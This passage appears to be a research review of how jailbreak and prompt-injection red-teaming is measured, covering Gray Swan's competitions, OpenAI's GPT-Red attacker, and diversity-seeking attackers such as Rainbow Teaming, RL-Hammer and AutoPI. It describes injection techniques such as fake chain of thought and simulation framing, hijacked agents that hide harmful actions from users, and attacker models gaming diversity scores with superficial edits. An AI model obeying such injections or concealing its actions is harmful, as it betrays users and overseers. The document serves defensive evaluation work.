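The shape of the curve depends on how many scenarios have a close to zero chance of being broken on each attempt. If every scenario has the same chance p, the share still unbroken after k attempts is (1 − p)^k. This falls exponentially, and doubling the number of attempts squares it. If the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average unbroken share is 1/(k + 1). This falls much more slowly, and ten times as many attempts leave about a tenth as many scenarios unbroken. This slower type of curve is called polynomial, or a power law. The Kempner Institute's *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* studies this question for repeated samples of a model's responses, and its subtitle refers to a crossover between polynomial and exponential behaviour. A forecaster who assumes one type of curve can be badly wrong if the model follows the other.

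Unlike mixture A, both types eventually approach 100%, so a tester who fits either of them assumes that every scenario can be broken. That assumption may be sensible for security planning, but it doesn't come from the data. If the attacker revises its attacks, the chances also change with k, so even a perfect estimate of today's p_s for every scenario would not be enough.

### Gray Swan's public scores

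Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes safety results for many models. Two of its benchmarks measure how well a model's safeguards resist jailbreaks seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. The headline score for each is the "chance of a break within one attempt", and 54 models have such a score.

| Model, November 2026 | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
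| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These scores are useful for comparing models under the same conditions. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. This makes a good score more meaningful but harder for outsiders to check.

Single-attempt scores are much less informative about an attacker who keeps trying. Over 100 independent attempts, a single-attempt failure rate of 1.4% could stay at 1.4% or rise to as much as 76%, and a rate of 5.7% could stay at 5.7% or rise to as much as 99.7%. These ranges overlap so much that Gemini 4 Neon could in principle do better than GPT-6.2 Astra at 100 attempts, though that may be unlikely. For weapons, where one complete answer could do serious harm and the attacker may be patient, the failure rate over many attempts is arguably more important.

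The word "attempt" also has more than one meaning on the tracker. In the public competitions, an attempt is a single user message, so a jailbreak that takes ten messages counts as ten attempts and one success. In the competition of November 2026, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant. These rates are not comparable with the scores on the two weapons benchmarks, which include both single messages and longer conversations.

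The competition figures also show how much attackers differ. Gray Swan lists 4,508 participants, who sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% per attempt. If every message had a 2.8% chance, someone who sent 100 would have a 94% chance of at least one break, and the average participant sent more than 1,200. Yet only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded. Many of the others may have sent only a few messages, but the successful ones averaged 133 breaks each, so the 2.8% average is a poor estimate of any one person's chance per attempt.

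## A public competition and GPT-Red on the same scenarios

Gray Swan has published much more about an earlier competition, which it ran in late 2025 with several AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models through prompt injection, and 8,648 succeeded. In 2026, OpenAI ran GPT-Red, its automated red teamer, on a replica of the same scenarios. Few other projects have tested people and a trained attacker on such similar problems.

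### An attack had to work and stay hidden

Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involve agents that use tools such as email, 15 involve agents that write code, and 8 involve agents that operate a computer through screenshots. In each, a user has already given the agent an ordinary task, and the participant fills in one slot in something the agent reads, such as the body of an email. The agent then has one turn to respond. Participants saw the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, which is more than a real attacker would usually know. The main results cover 37 scenarios because Dziemian and colleagues left out four pilot scenarios.

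An attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, with a pass mark of 7. Dziemian and colleagues required concealment because users tend to read only the final reply, and a reply that mentions a suspicious instruction would reveal the attack.

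This rule changed the results a good deal. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the second check, for an overall success rate of 8.5%, the highest of the 13. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5%. Only 24% of the attempts in which it took the harmful action passed the second check, so it must have taken that action in roughly 2% of all attempts. Gemini was therefore about 17 times as vulnerable as Opus under the competition's rule, but only about eight times as vulnerable if any harmful action counts. The second comparison may matter more to someone whose agent has deleted files or sent out a password.

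The rates also depend on the denominator. Participants could see the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted 67,634 attempts, about a quarter of the total. The published rates divide by all attempts and average 3.2%, but dividing by submissions would give 12.8%. The share of scenarios broken is higher still. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%) after about 12,000 attempts, and attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in all 37.

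### What the participants contributed

Participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and could choose which scenarios and models to attack. Gray Swan hid the models' names so that their reputations wouldn't influence those choices. Most models attracted a similar number of people, but the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity.

Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 techniques, with success rates from 1.6% to 4.3%. The most successful was fake chain of thought, in which the injected text imitates the agent's reasoning. Damianakis and Psounis point out that nearly all 27 concern how an attacker writes the injection. Attackers could vary little else, because the competition fixed their goal and where the injection would appear.

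Some of the most broadly effective attacks each came from one person. Dziemian and colleagues searched the successful attacks for nearly identical texts that worked in several scenarios, and found five templates. One participant supplied every example of the most effective template, which presents the agent's situation as a simulation and worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Three of the other four templates also came from one person each. A large crowd is useful partly because it is more likely to include someone who finds such an attack, and a competition with half as many people might easily have missed the best one.

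Many successes can come from a few weaknesses, because someone with a reliable template can keep succeeding by rewording it or moving it to another scenario. Successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts, which Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, describes as no sign of a plateau. A count of newly broken scenarios or newly successful techniques would be better evidence than this rise that people were still making discoveries.

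Gray Swan also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44–81% of the time, while none of those that had succeeded against the open-weight model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A fixed set of attacks collected mostly from weak models is therefore a poor test of a strong one. Some attacks also failed when Gray Swan reran them on the same model they had succeeded against, so a single success doesn't show that an attack is reliable.

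### How GPT-Red trains

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which opposing models improve by competing. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against a varied group of defender models. Its training used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

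In each round, the training system picks a task, a defender, a place for the injection and a goal, such as deleting a directory or sending a secret key to an outside server. GPT-Red drafts an attack and can test it on the defender a limited number of times. It sometimes receives a record of everything the defender did in response, and often the probabilities that the defender assigned to its words. It then submits one final attack, and the system inserts it into the defender's task. GPT-Red earns a reward if this attack achieves the goal, but nothing if the attack altered anything a realistic attacker couldn't reach. The defender earns its reward by resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so it can't do well simply by refusing to work.

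In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of techniques. This is natural, because an attack that works every time earns as much reward as a new one. Wallace and colleagues countered this by using many defenders, each robust to different attacks, so that no single technique would work on all of them. Other developers instead reward variety directly.

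To check whether the change had worked, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version against nine fixed defenders and tried the attacks it had found for each one on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which suggests the attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses. Some of those failures could be due to chance, as with Gray Swan's reruns. Even if the attacks did differ between defenders, the test does not measure how many techniques GPT-Red can use successfully, so its technique coverage remains unclear.

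Wallace and colleagues also tested whether an attacker does better by learning from failures than by simply trying again, a comparison missing from the benchmark by Jain and colleagues. They gave the same attacking model, not GPT-Red itself, a fixed number of queries. In this test, the model broke more test cases when it could read the results of earlier queries than when it made the same number of independent attempts, and the gap widened as the number of queries grew.

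### Why 84% and 13% are hard to compare

According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a post announcing the model, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in the replica of the competition, compared with 13% for people. The target model was the same and GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals, but much else differed.

The 13% is not the share of scenarios that people collectively broke in the original competition. Gray Swan's collection of successful attacks includes 109 against GPT-5.1, with no more than nine from any scenario, so people must have broken at least 13 of the 37 scenarios, or 35%. The true share is probably higher, because GPT-5.1 was tested in only the second of the two main rounds. The 13% is also too high to be a success rate per attempt, because no model in the competition had a rate above 8.5%.

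Wallace and colleagues say they removed the human-written attack from each test case and had a model write a new one. The 13% is therefore most likely the success rate of individual human attacks when OpenAI ran them on GPT-5.1, though many of the people who wrote them would have been attacking other models. GPT-Red could practise on GPT-5.1 before submitting an attack. That advantage was large even for an untrained attacker. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack without practising, and much better once it could query the target.

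GPT-Red also had the advantage of having trained against a range of OpenAI's earlier models, which may have included GPT-5.1. The comparison also has no common measure for a participant's hours and GPT-Red's computing. A fairer comparison would give each side the same number of queries to the same model, count the scenarios each broke, and report the human time and computing used.

The comparison between GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 is better controlled because both had the same tools and the same number of queries to the target. GPT-Red still had the higher success rate, so its training did make it a better attacker. The two also attacked an OpenAI coding agent in ten scenarios involving data theft. They made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks.

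GPT-Red also worked against a real system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a close simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI had provided the simulation and a description of the system, which an outsider would probably lack.

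Wallace and colleagues caution that the 84% does not show that GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people may think of new scenarios or classes of attack. The replica could not measure that ability, since both sides worked from a list of scenarios that someone else had designed.

### From 0.05% to 20.0%

After using GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that Sol, the most capable of the model's three variants, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. Anthropic reports that on Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, an attacker breaks Sol 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The table includes these and other results for Sol.

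| Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol | Success rate | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, direct | 0.05% | Attempts |
| GPT-Red, indirect | 3.77% | Attempts |
| Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | 3.1% | Attempts |
| Gray Swan benchmark, up to 15 attempts | 20.0% | Scenarios |

The biggest difference is the type of attack. In OpenAI's direct tests, the attacker writes a message in the conversation to try to override higher-priority instructions, such as a developer's order never to reveal a secret number. Gray Swan's benchmark uses only indirect attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's own figure of 3.77% for GPT-Red's indirect attacks on Sol, about 75 times the direct rate.

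One possible reason is that the format of a conversation labels each message as coming from the developer or the user. An agent reading an email has a harder task because it has to use the contents while ignoring any instructions that don't come from its user.

The units also differ, but that alone could not explain the gap between 0.05% and 20.0%. A 0.05% chance per attempt would grow to only 0.75% over 15 attempts, even if every scenario were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent. Over the same 15 attempts, the 3.77% rate could stay at 3.77% or rise to as much as 43.8%, depending on how the successes were spread across scenarios. Gray Swan's 20.0% is well within that range, so the two companies' results are compatible. The extra attempts account for a factor of about six in the 400-fold gap between 0.05% and 20.0%, and the different attacks, scenarios and prior training account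 for the other factor of about 60.

Both figures have further limits. OpenAI's 0.05% is an average over environments it had kept out of training, but that training included GPT-Red's attacks on other environments. Gray Swan's benchmark uses 1,130 attacks by people, which its developers selected because they worked on many models, so they are stronger than a typical human attempt. They are also static, and an attacker who adapted them to Sol might do better. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and it tested Sol through OpenAI's public service, which may include extra safeguards. If so, the model alone would probably have done worse than 20.0%.

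An older kind of test, which places a set of known injections in connected apps, would have missed the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for an August update, reports that the new version of Sol resisted essentially all of these injections, as did GPT-5.5 Instant, an earlier model.

### Training and testing against the same attacker

OpenAI took several steps to keep its training and test data apart. Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept one dataset from each area of use, and all the agentic coding tasks, out of training. On these held-out sets, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks, and 89% on the best set. Some of the recorded failures may be grading errors.

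These precautions help to show that GPT-5.6 didn't just memorise particular attacks. They provide less evidence about how it would do against other attackers, because GPT-Red wrote both the training attacks and most of the test attacks. The 0.05% result could mean that GPT-5.6 became robust in general, or only that it learned to recognise the kinds of attack GPT-Red tends to use.

Newer attacks by people can help distinguish the two, and on Gray Swan's benchmark, Sol resisted them only slightly better than GPT-5.5. The success rate within 15 attempts was 20.8% against GPT-5.5 and 20.0% against Sol. Yet GPT-Red could reliably break GPT-5.5, and Wallace and colleagues report that its success rate fell with each new model. GPT-5.5 had already been trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red, so comparing it with Sol doesn't measure the full effect of the method. Still, the latest round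 of training seems to have helped much more against GPT-Red than against these human attacks.

The order of the three variants also changed. GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded least often against Luna, at 2.94%, compared with 3.32% for Terra and 3.77% for Sol. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks succeeded most often against Luna, at 43.9% within 15 attempts, compared with 30.4% for Terra and 20.0% for Sol. The difference in units doesn't explain this reversal. If attempts are independent, Luna's figure requires an average success rate of at least 3.8% per attempt, which is above Sol's 3.1%. The small differences in OpenAI's test could be noise, but a developer who relied on that test would not have known that attacks succeeded more than twice as often against Luna as against Sol within 15 attempts.

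Schneier (2026), commenting on the same benchmark in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, writes that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. Fake chain of thought is one of those cases. An early version of GPT-Red found this technique independently, and it succeeded against GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time but succeeds against Sol less than 10% of the time. People were also using the technique in the competition, and this large improvement could prevent real attacks. It doesn't show how Sol would respond to a technique that GPT-Red never found.

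GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in the 2025 competition dataset, since the one apparent success was a grading error. Wallace and colleagues list these attacks as held out, so this is some evidence that the model resists attacks other than GPT-Red's. But the attacks were several months old, and people had written them for earlier models. The human attacks in Gray Swan's newer benchmark were much more successful.

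GPT-Red's low success rate may also be temporary. In a separate self-play experiment with a different attacking model, Wallace and colleagues saw the attacker's success rate fall when the defender learned to resist its current technique, then recover as the attacker switched to another. A test during one of those dips would have made the defender look robust. GPT-Red had finished training before OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6, so it had no chance to learn new techniques from this particular defender, although it could still revise an attack during a test. In Nasr and colleagues' tests of defences, by contrast, the attacker moved second.

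OpenAI could reverse the order by resuming GPT-Red's training with the finished GPT-5.6 as its opponent, then testing the retrained attacker on scenarios it hadn't seen. The experiment would be more informative with an independently developed attacker whose attacks had never entered OpenAI's training data. Gray Swan plans to hold quarterly competitions with new scenarios and current models, which would provide a similar check with human attackers.

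## Red teams that search for different ways to break a model

Automated red teams often settle on a narrow range of attacks, as OpenAI saw in its early GPT-Red experiments. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) says that automated red teamers tend either to repeat known strategies or to produce new attacks that don't work. Several groups have built attackers that deliberately look for variety, and their results show that an attacker can break more scenarios while finding fewer ways to break them.

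### Why success alone narrows the search

Suppose an attacker has two techniques, A and B, which succeed with probabilities a and b. If it uses A for a share q of its attempts, its average success rate is

qa + (1 − q)b.

The success rate is linear in q, so no mixture of the two techniques beats using the better one alone. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, an attacker that splits its attempts equally succeeds 55% of the time, compared with 60% for one that uses only A. A developer would want to know about B, but the attacker gains nothing by demonstrating it. If the two work equally well, every mixture earns the same reward, and chance can decide which technique the attacker settles on.

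Reinforcement learning gradually narrows the range of techniques an attacking model uses. In the method that He and colleagues examined, the attacking model writes several candidates for each case, and training makes it more likely to produce those that score above the group's average. Once one formulation works, close variants of it make up more of each group, so other techniques have fewer chances to succeed.

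The attacker in that analysis, RL-Hammer, comes from *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025). It tends to converge on a single pattern that works for many different goals, although training runs with different random seeds can settle on different patterns. One pattern was a fixed opening and closing around the attacker's goal, so anyone who knew it could write attacks without the trained model. RL-Hammer's developers had removed a standard penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point, because the penalty reduced success, but it might also have preserved some variety.

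Attackers can also come to rely on a few strategies without reinforcement learning. PIMiner builds a library of attack strategies before it runs on the test scenarios. Damianakis and Psounis note that about 80% of the examples it shows its attacking model come from two of its seven strategies.

### Two answers from 2024

One way to find varied attacks is to make each prompt compete only with others of the same kind. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) uses a grid of ten kinds of harm and ten styles of attack, and stores the best prompt found for each of the 100 cells. In each step, the search picks a stored prompt at random and a different cell to fill, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell's harm, then its attack style. A judge model compares the target's response to the new prompt with its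 response to the cell's current one, and the search keeps the prompt that produced the more harmful response. A very successful role-play prompt therefore can't replace a weaker one that relies on misspellings.

After 2,000 search steps against Llama 2-chat 7B, about 92% of the 100 stored prompts produced unsafe responses. The search did worse when it wrote every prompt from scratch or rewrote prompts only within their own cells. Attacks that worked in one cell were evidently good starting points for others.

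A grid doesn't guarantee variety, because its categories overlap and nearly the same wording can fill many cells. Samvelyan and colleagues therefore discard a new prompt if it is too similar to the one it came from. Removing this filter raised the success rate from 92% to 99%, but it made the prompts so repetitive that an ordinary compression program could shrink them about twice as much.

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, changed the reward instead. In this OpenAI method, a language model first writes a long list of goals, each with its own test of success. An attacking model then makes several attempts at each goal and can see its earlier ones. Its reward is a product:

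reward = success × similarity to an example attack × difference from earlier attempts × brevity.

The similarity term applies only to the first attempt and the difference term only to later ones. Because the terms are multiplied, an attack must be both effective and original to score well.

Beutel and colleagues measure difference using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that related texts get similar lists. The difference term is one minus the attempt's similarity to the closest earlier attempt. Two attacks can have different embeddings only because their goals differ, so the researchers remove the part of each embedding that reflects the goal and compare the rest as a rough measure of style. They added the brevity term after finding that the attacker could raise its diversity by padding attacks with arbitrary text.

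The table shows results for jailbreaks against GPT-4 Turbo. Higher diversity scores mean more varied attacks.

| Attacker | Success per attempt | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, with no attack training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained only for success | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Trained with goals and examples | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Full method | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

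The full method's success rate per attempt was 17 percentage points lower than that of training only for success. But when Beutel and colleagues counted only the best of the ten attempts at each goal (ASR@10), both kinds of training reached 100%, so the extra variety did not lower ASR@10, at least on this fairly weak target.

This measure of success is lenient because it requires only that a general moderation filter flag the response. By the tests written for the individual goals, attackers trained over several attempts succeeded only 3% of the time, and the one trained only for success never succeeded. The attackers mostly got the target to produce something harmful, but not what the goal called for, so the list of goals added less variety than one might expect from its length.

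### Satisfying a diversity score with superficial edits

RL-Hammer's developers also tried rewarding variety, but the attacks changed only superficially. When they rewarded low word overlap between attacks, the overlap score fell from 0.56 to 0.02 and the attacks still succeeded every time, but on reading them the developers found that the attacker had changed letter case and swapped words. When they rewarded distance between embeddings, the similarity score fell from 0.65 to 0.36 with a 99% success rate, but the attacker had put irrelevant questions in front of the same core attack.

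The measures also disagreed. The attacker that had learned to vary its words produced attacks with an embedding similarity of 0.72, so by this measure they were less varied than attacks produced with no diversity reward. Another attacker, rewarded according to a language model's rating of how similar its attacks were, cut that rating from 0.96 to zero while its embedding similarity stayed at about 0.65. Either the language model detected real differences that the embeddings missed, or the attacker had learned to fool it.

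Beutel et al. similarly found that an earlier method's attacks seemed diverse by their measures but fairly uniform to a human reader. He et al. explain that this happens because two attacks can be very different sentences and still use the same strategy, just as similar sentences can use different ones. A more direct approach is to list the techniques and check which ones work.

### AutoPI's sweep through a taxonomy

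AutoPI, which Damianakis and Psounis released in November 2026, uses their PIAtlas taxonomy to search for prompt injections and to measure how varied the injections are. The taxonomy describes a model's reaction to a text as a series of decisions about, for example, who wrote it, whether it is an instruction and whether there is a good reason to comply. Each class of attack changes the part of the text that one decision depends on.

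| What the attacker changes | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction itself | 7 | 26 |
| The apparent source | 5 | 14 |
| How legible the text is | 8 | 29 |
| The reason to comply | 7 | 32 |
| The situation or role | 4 | 13 |
| The form of the response | 3 | 18 |
| Total | 34 | 132 |

For each scenario, AutoPI can start with a fixed attack, or seed. For AgentDojo, the seed is an attack that comes with the benchmark. AutoPI then goes through the 132 sub-techniques in its taxonomy. For each one, an attacking model receives the definition, usually with an example, and writes one short injection of that kind for the scenario. If the injection fails, a judge model reads the transcript and diagnoses the failure, for instance that the agent treated the text as data and ignored it. The attacking model can then write up to three variants that use the same sub-technique. Including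 the seed, this allows at most 1 + 132 + 3 × 132 = 529 attempts per scenario. AutoPI can also skip the taxonomy and use every attempt to rewrite the seed.

Damianakis and Psounis ran both strategies on about 949 AgentDojo scenarios, with Qwen3.6-35B as both the attacker and the target. With 529 attempts per scenario, rewriting the seed broke 67.0% of scenarios and the sweep broke 42.9%. But the successful rewrites used only 20 of the 34 techniques, while the sweep's successful attacks used 31.

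Damianakis and Psounis also compared AutoPI with attackers that prepare in advance. PIMiner had built its library on AgentDojo scenarios against the same target. Climbing the Hill had trained against other models, which took an estimated 78 or more hours of GPU time. To make the comparison fair, they limited each attacker's total computing, including any preparation, to the amount the full sweep had used.

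| Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken | Techniques with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed alone | 1 | 10.4% | 5 |
| Sweep without rewriting | 133 | 24.4% | 26 |
| Sweep with rewriting | 529 | 42.9% | 31 |
| PIMiner | 32 | 57.3% | 22 |
| Rewriting the seed | 601 | 68.2% | 20 |
| Climbing the Hill | 41 | 84.1% | 21 |

The technique counts for PIMiner and Climbing the Hill come from longer runs with 100 attempts per scenario, so the compute limit did not lower them. Preparation made a large difference to success. Climbing the Hill broke 42.6% of scenarios on its first attempt, about as many as the sweep broke with 529 attempts.

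Rewriting the seed works well because the seed is already close to many successful attacks, but the rewrites stay so close to it that they use few different techniques. About 99% of the successful rewrites kept at least one technique from the seed. Rewriting had found all 20 of its techniques by the 100th attempt, and the next 500 attempts added none. The sweep had found 24 by the 100th attempt and was still finding more.

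Together, the two strategies broke 70.6% of scenarios, only about two dozen more scenarios than rewriting the seed had broken alone. Most of the sweep's techniques were therefore other ways to break scenarios that the seed's descendants could already break. These extra techniques matter mainly to a developer deciding what to fix, since they add little to an estimate of whether an attacker can succeed. A defence that blocked every false claim of authority might stop nearly all of Climbing the Hill's existing attacks but leave many other techniques working.

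The advantage of rewriting also depends on having a good seed. AutoPI reused the AgentDojo seed on the 41 scenarios from Gray Swan's 2025 competition, where the seed itself broke none. After 529 attempts, rewriting the seed had broken 12 scenarios and the sweep had broken 14. The difference is small, but here the sweep's variety no longer came with less success.

Damianakis and Psounis also tested three defences that restrict what an agent can do, a kind that the earlier retests had left out. They replayed one of AutoPI's successful injections for each of 351 scenarios. The injections worked again in 7.7% of scenarios with Progent, 2.6% with DRIFT and 8.3% with ROPE. The defences also lowered the agent's completion of ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points. These were static attacks chosen against an undefended model, so an attacker who adapted to the defences would probably succeed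 more often.

### Six successes against Claude Haiku 5.5

Claude Haiku 5.5 was much harder to break. Damianakis and Psounis tested it on a sample of 97 AgentDojo scenarios, and no attacker succeeded in more than six (6.2%). Climbing the Hill and PIMiner each succeeded in five.

AutoPI's summary reports a success rate against this model 20% to 50% higher than other adaptive attackers achieved, and coverage of technique classes 25% to 400% higher. The 20% figure reflects success in six scenarios rather than five. The 400% figure compares five technique classes with the one class covered by the attacker AutoDojo, whose four successes all used the same text.

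The sweep's six successful injections used nine techniques. Four of the six came from scenarios that the seed alone also breaks, and the seed contains five of the nine techniques. The evidence for the other four techniques, and for two of the five classes, therefore comes from only two injections. This is enough to show that Haiku 5.5 has some weakness outside the seed's techniques, but far too little to rank the attackers or tell which techniques the model resists.

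### Choosing the consequence as well as the wording

AutoPI attacks scenarios that someone else designed. *ASPIRE*, from researchers at Google and Michigan State University, has the attacker design more of the scenario. The attacker examines the agent's tools, then chooses a harmful consequence, an injection method and a place to put the injection. It also writes the innocent user request that leads the agent to read the injected text. A graph records which routes from untrusted text to harmful action have worked and where others have failed.

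Two language-model components use this record to propose tests. One repairs tests that nearly worked and tries successful ones in new places, while the other explores unconfirmed routes. *ASPIRE* reports results on AgentDojo for the system with only one of these components.

| Search | Success per test | Distinct vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
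| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

The exploit-only search had the higher success rate but found less than a third as many vulnerabilities as exploration did. Unlike AutoPI's two strategies, the combined search did better on both measures, so variety and success do not always conflict.

These success rates are not comparable with AutoPI's because they are measured on tests the attacker designed for itself, and it can raise its rate by choosing easier ones. Other automated attackers in the same study had to work with fixed user tasks and succeeded less than 1% of the time. Some of that gap must come from this attacker's freedom to write the user's request as well as the attack. The study also counts each combination of consequence, method and place as a separate vulnerability, so one method that works in ten places counts ten times.

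Counting distinct vulnerabilities can still change how effective a defence appears. PIGuard reduced the attack success rate the most, from 52.4% to 42.0%, while MELON reduced it to 51.0%. But Damianakis and Psounis point out that MELON removed 18.8% of the distinct vulnerabilities, compared with 12.5% for PIGuard, and that neither reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

### What narrow attack data does to training

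Developers train models on the attacks that red teamers find, so a lack of variety in those attacks can leave a gap in the model's defences. In a pilot experiment to test this, He and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on static attacks plus new ones from RL-Hammer. The RL-Hammer attacks turned out to cluster on two templates. The success rate of one family of attacks not included in the training then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

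Narrow training helped overall, even against attacks it had not covered. The average success rate of the unseen static attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, and an adaptive search broke 40.0% of its cases instead of 57.5%. But the training left the model no better defended against at least one family of attacks. That family's success rate rose by five points. If He and colleagues measured it on all 420 of their static cases, the rise is 21 cases, which could be chance.

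They also tried to make the training data more varied. A language model describes the strategy behind each new attack, and the system compares this description with a dictionary of strategies it has already seen. The attacker gets a higher reward if its attack is a poor match for the strategies in the dictionary. Because the system compares strategies instead of sentences, changing only the letter case should add no reward.

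He and colleagues trained a fresh defender on the attacks from each of five successive phases and tested each defender on an attack that none of them had seen. The attack's success rate rose from 20% in the first phase to 25% in the fifth without the diversity reward, and fell from 50% to 20% with it. The drop is encouraging, but the two series started so far apart that the final five-point difference is weak evidence that the reward helps.

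Training on Rainbow Teaming's prompts had larger effects. Samvelyan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-chat 7B on 1,200 of them and kept 300 for testing. The success rate on those 300 fell from 92% to 0.3%. A different attack method's success rate also fell, from 14% to zero, so the training gave some protection against attacks it hadn't included. But when they ran Rainbow Teaming again against the retrained model, 39% of the new prompts succeeded. The 0.3% rate, measured on static prompts found against the original model, greatly overstated how well the retrained model would resist a new search by the same method.

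Training a model to resist one kind of attack can also make it more vulnerable to a related kind that the training leaves out. Damianakis and Psounis cite Anthropic's account of training a model to recognise injections in tool output, which made early versions more likely to follow instructions hidden in text that a user had pasted. They offer AutoPI's attacks as broader training material but have not yet trained a model on them, so the predicted benefit of covering 31 techniques instead of 21 is untested.

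### Problems with technique coverage

Technique coverage has weaknesses, but it is harder to inflate than a score based on words or embeddings, because changing letter case or adding an irrelevant question doesn't add a technique.

The coverage measure depends on its list of techniques. Damianakis and Psounis call PIAtlas's six classes a heuristic, and they call their claim that the classes cover the possible attacks a hypothesis that new attacks could refute. A different taxonomy might split one technique into five or merge five into one, which would change every attacker's coverage. AutoPI also has an advantage because it searches the same list that the measure uses. As a check, its developers compared the variety of the attacks using embeddings, which don't use the taxonomy. Across all scenarios, PIMiner's attacks were about as varied as the sweep's according to one embedding model and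 more varied according to another. On scenarios that the seed did not break, the sweep's attacks were more varied according to both models. The sweep's attacks therefore do seem to be unusually varied, but by less than 31 against 22 suggests.

A complete list of single techniques would also leave out most combinations. Real injections usually combine several techniques, whereas the sweep covers them one at a time. The 132 sub-techniques can form 8,646 pairs and 374,660 sets of three.

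Claude Opus 5.5 labels each successful attack in three separate calls, without being told which attacker wrote it, and a technique counts if at least two of the calls return it. This is better than assuming that each attack uses the intended technique, since only 78% of the labelled successes from the sweep itself contained the technique AutoPI had specified. But a single wrong label can add a technique to an attacker's total. The provider's safety filter also blocked some of the labelling calls, which removed about 10% of PIMiner's successes and 5% of Climbing the Hill's, but hardly any of AutoPI's. The missing labels can only have lowered the other attackers' coverage.

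Coverage also rises with the number of successes. If technique t appears in a share p_t of an attacker's successes, the expected number of techniques in a random sample of k successes is roughly

the sum over all techniques of 1 − (1 − p_t)^k.

This has the same form as ASR@k, with techniques instead of scenarios. A technique that appears in 1% of successes has a 6% chance of appearing at least once in six successes, a 63% chance in 98 and a 98% chance in 400. Damianakis and Psounis therefore compared equal samples of 98 successes. The sweep averaged 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. The sweep still led, but its advantage over PIMiner fell from nine techniques to 2.5.

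With very small samples, the order can reverse. In samples of eight successes on the competition scenarios, PIMiner averaged 16.9 techniques and the sweep 8.8, because PIMiner's long injections combined about five techniques each, while the sweep's combined fewer than two. A single elaborate attack can add more coverage than several simple ones, even if only one of its techniques mattered.

Coverage counts a technique once, whether it worked in one scenario or 500. *ASPIRE* also reports how evenly successes are spread, using a score that is 1 if every category has an equal share and 0 if one category has them all. Two attacking models scored similarly across injection methods, at 0.78 and 0.77. Across harmful consequences, the stronger model scored 0.90 and the weaker one 0.59. The weaker model's successes were therefore concentrated in fewer kinds of harm, which a count of working methods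 would not have shown.

AutoPI stops attacking a scenario as soon as one technique succeeds, so the order in which it tries techniques affects which ones are recorded as successful. It tries most ways of faking a source early and most kinds of obfuscation late, when only the harder scenarios remain. In all, 54 of the 132 sub-techniques never appeared in a success, some perhaps only because they came late in the sweep.

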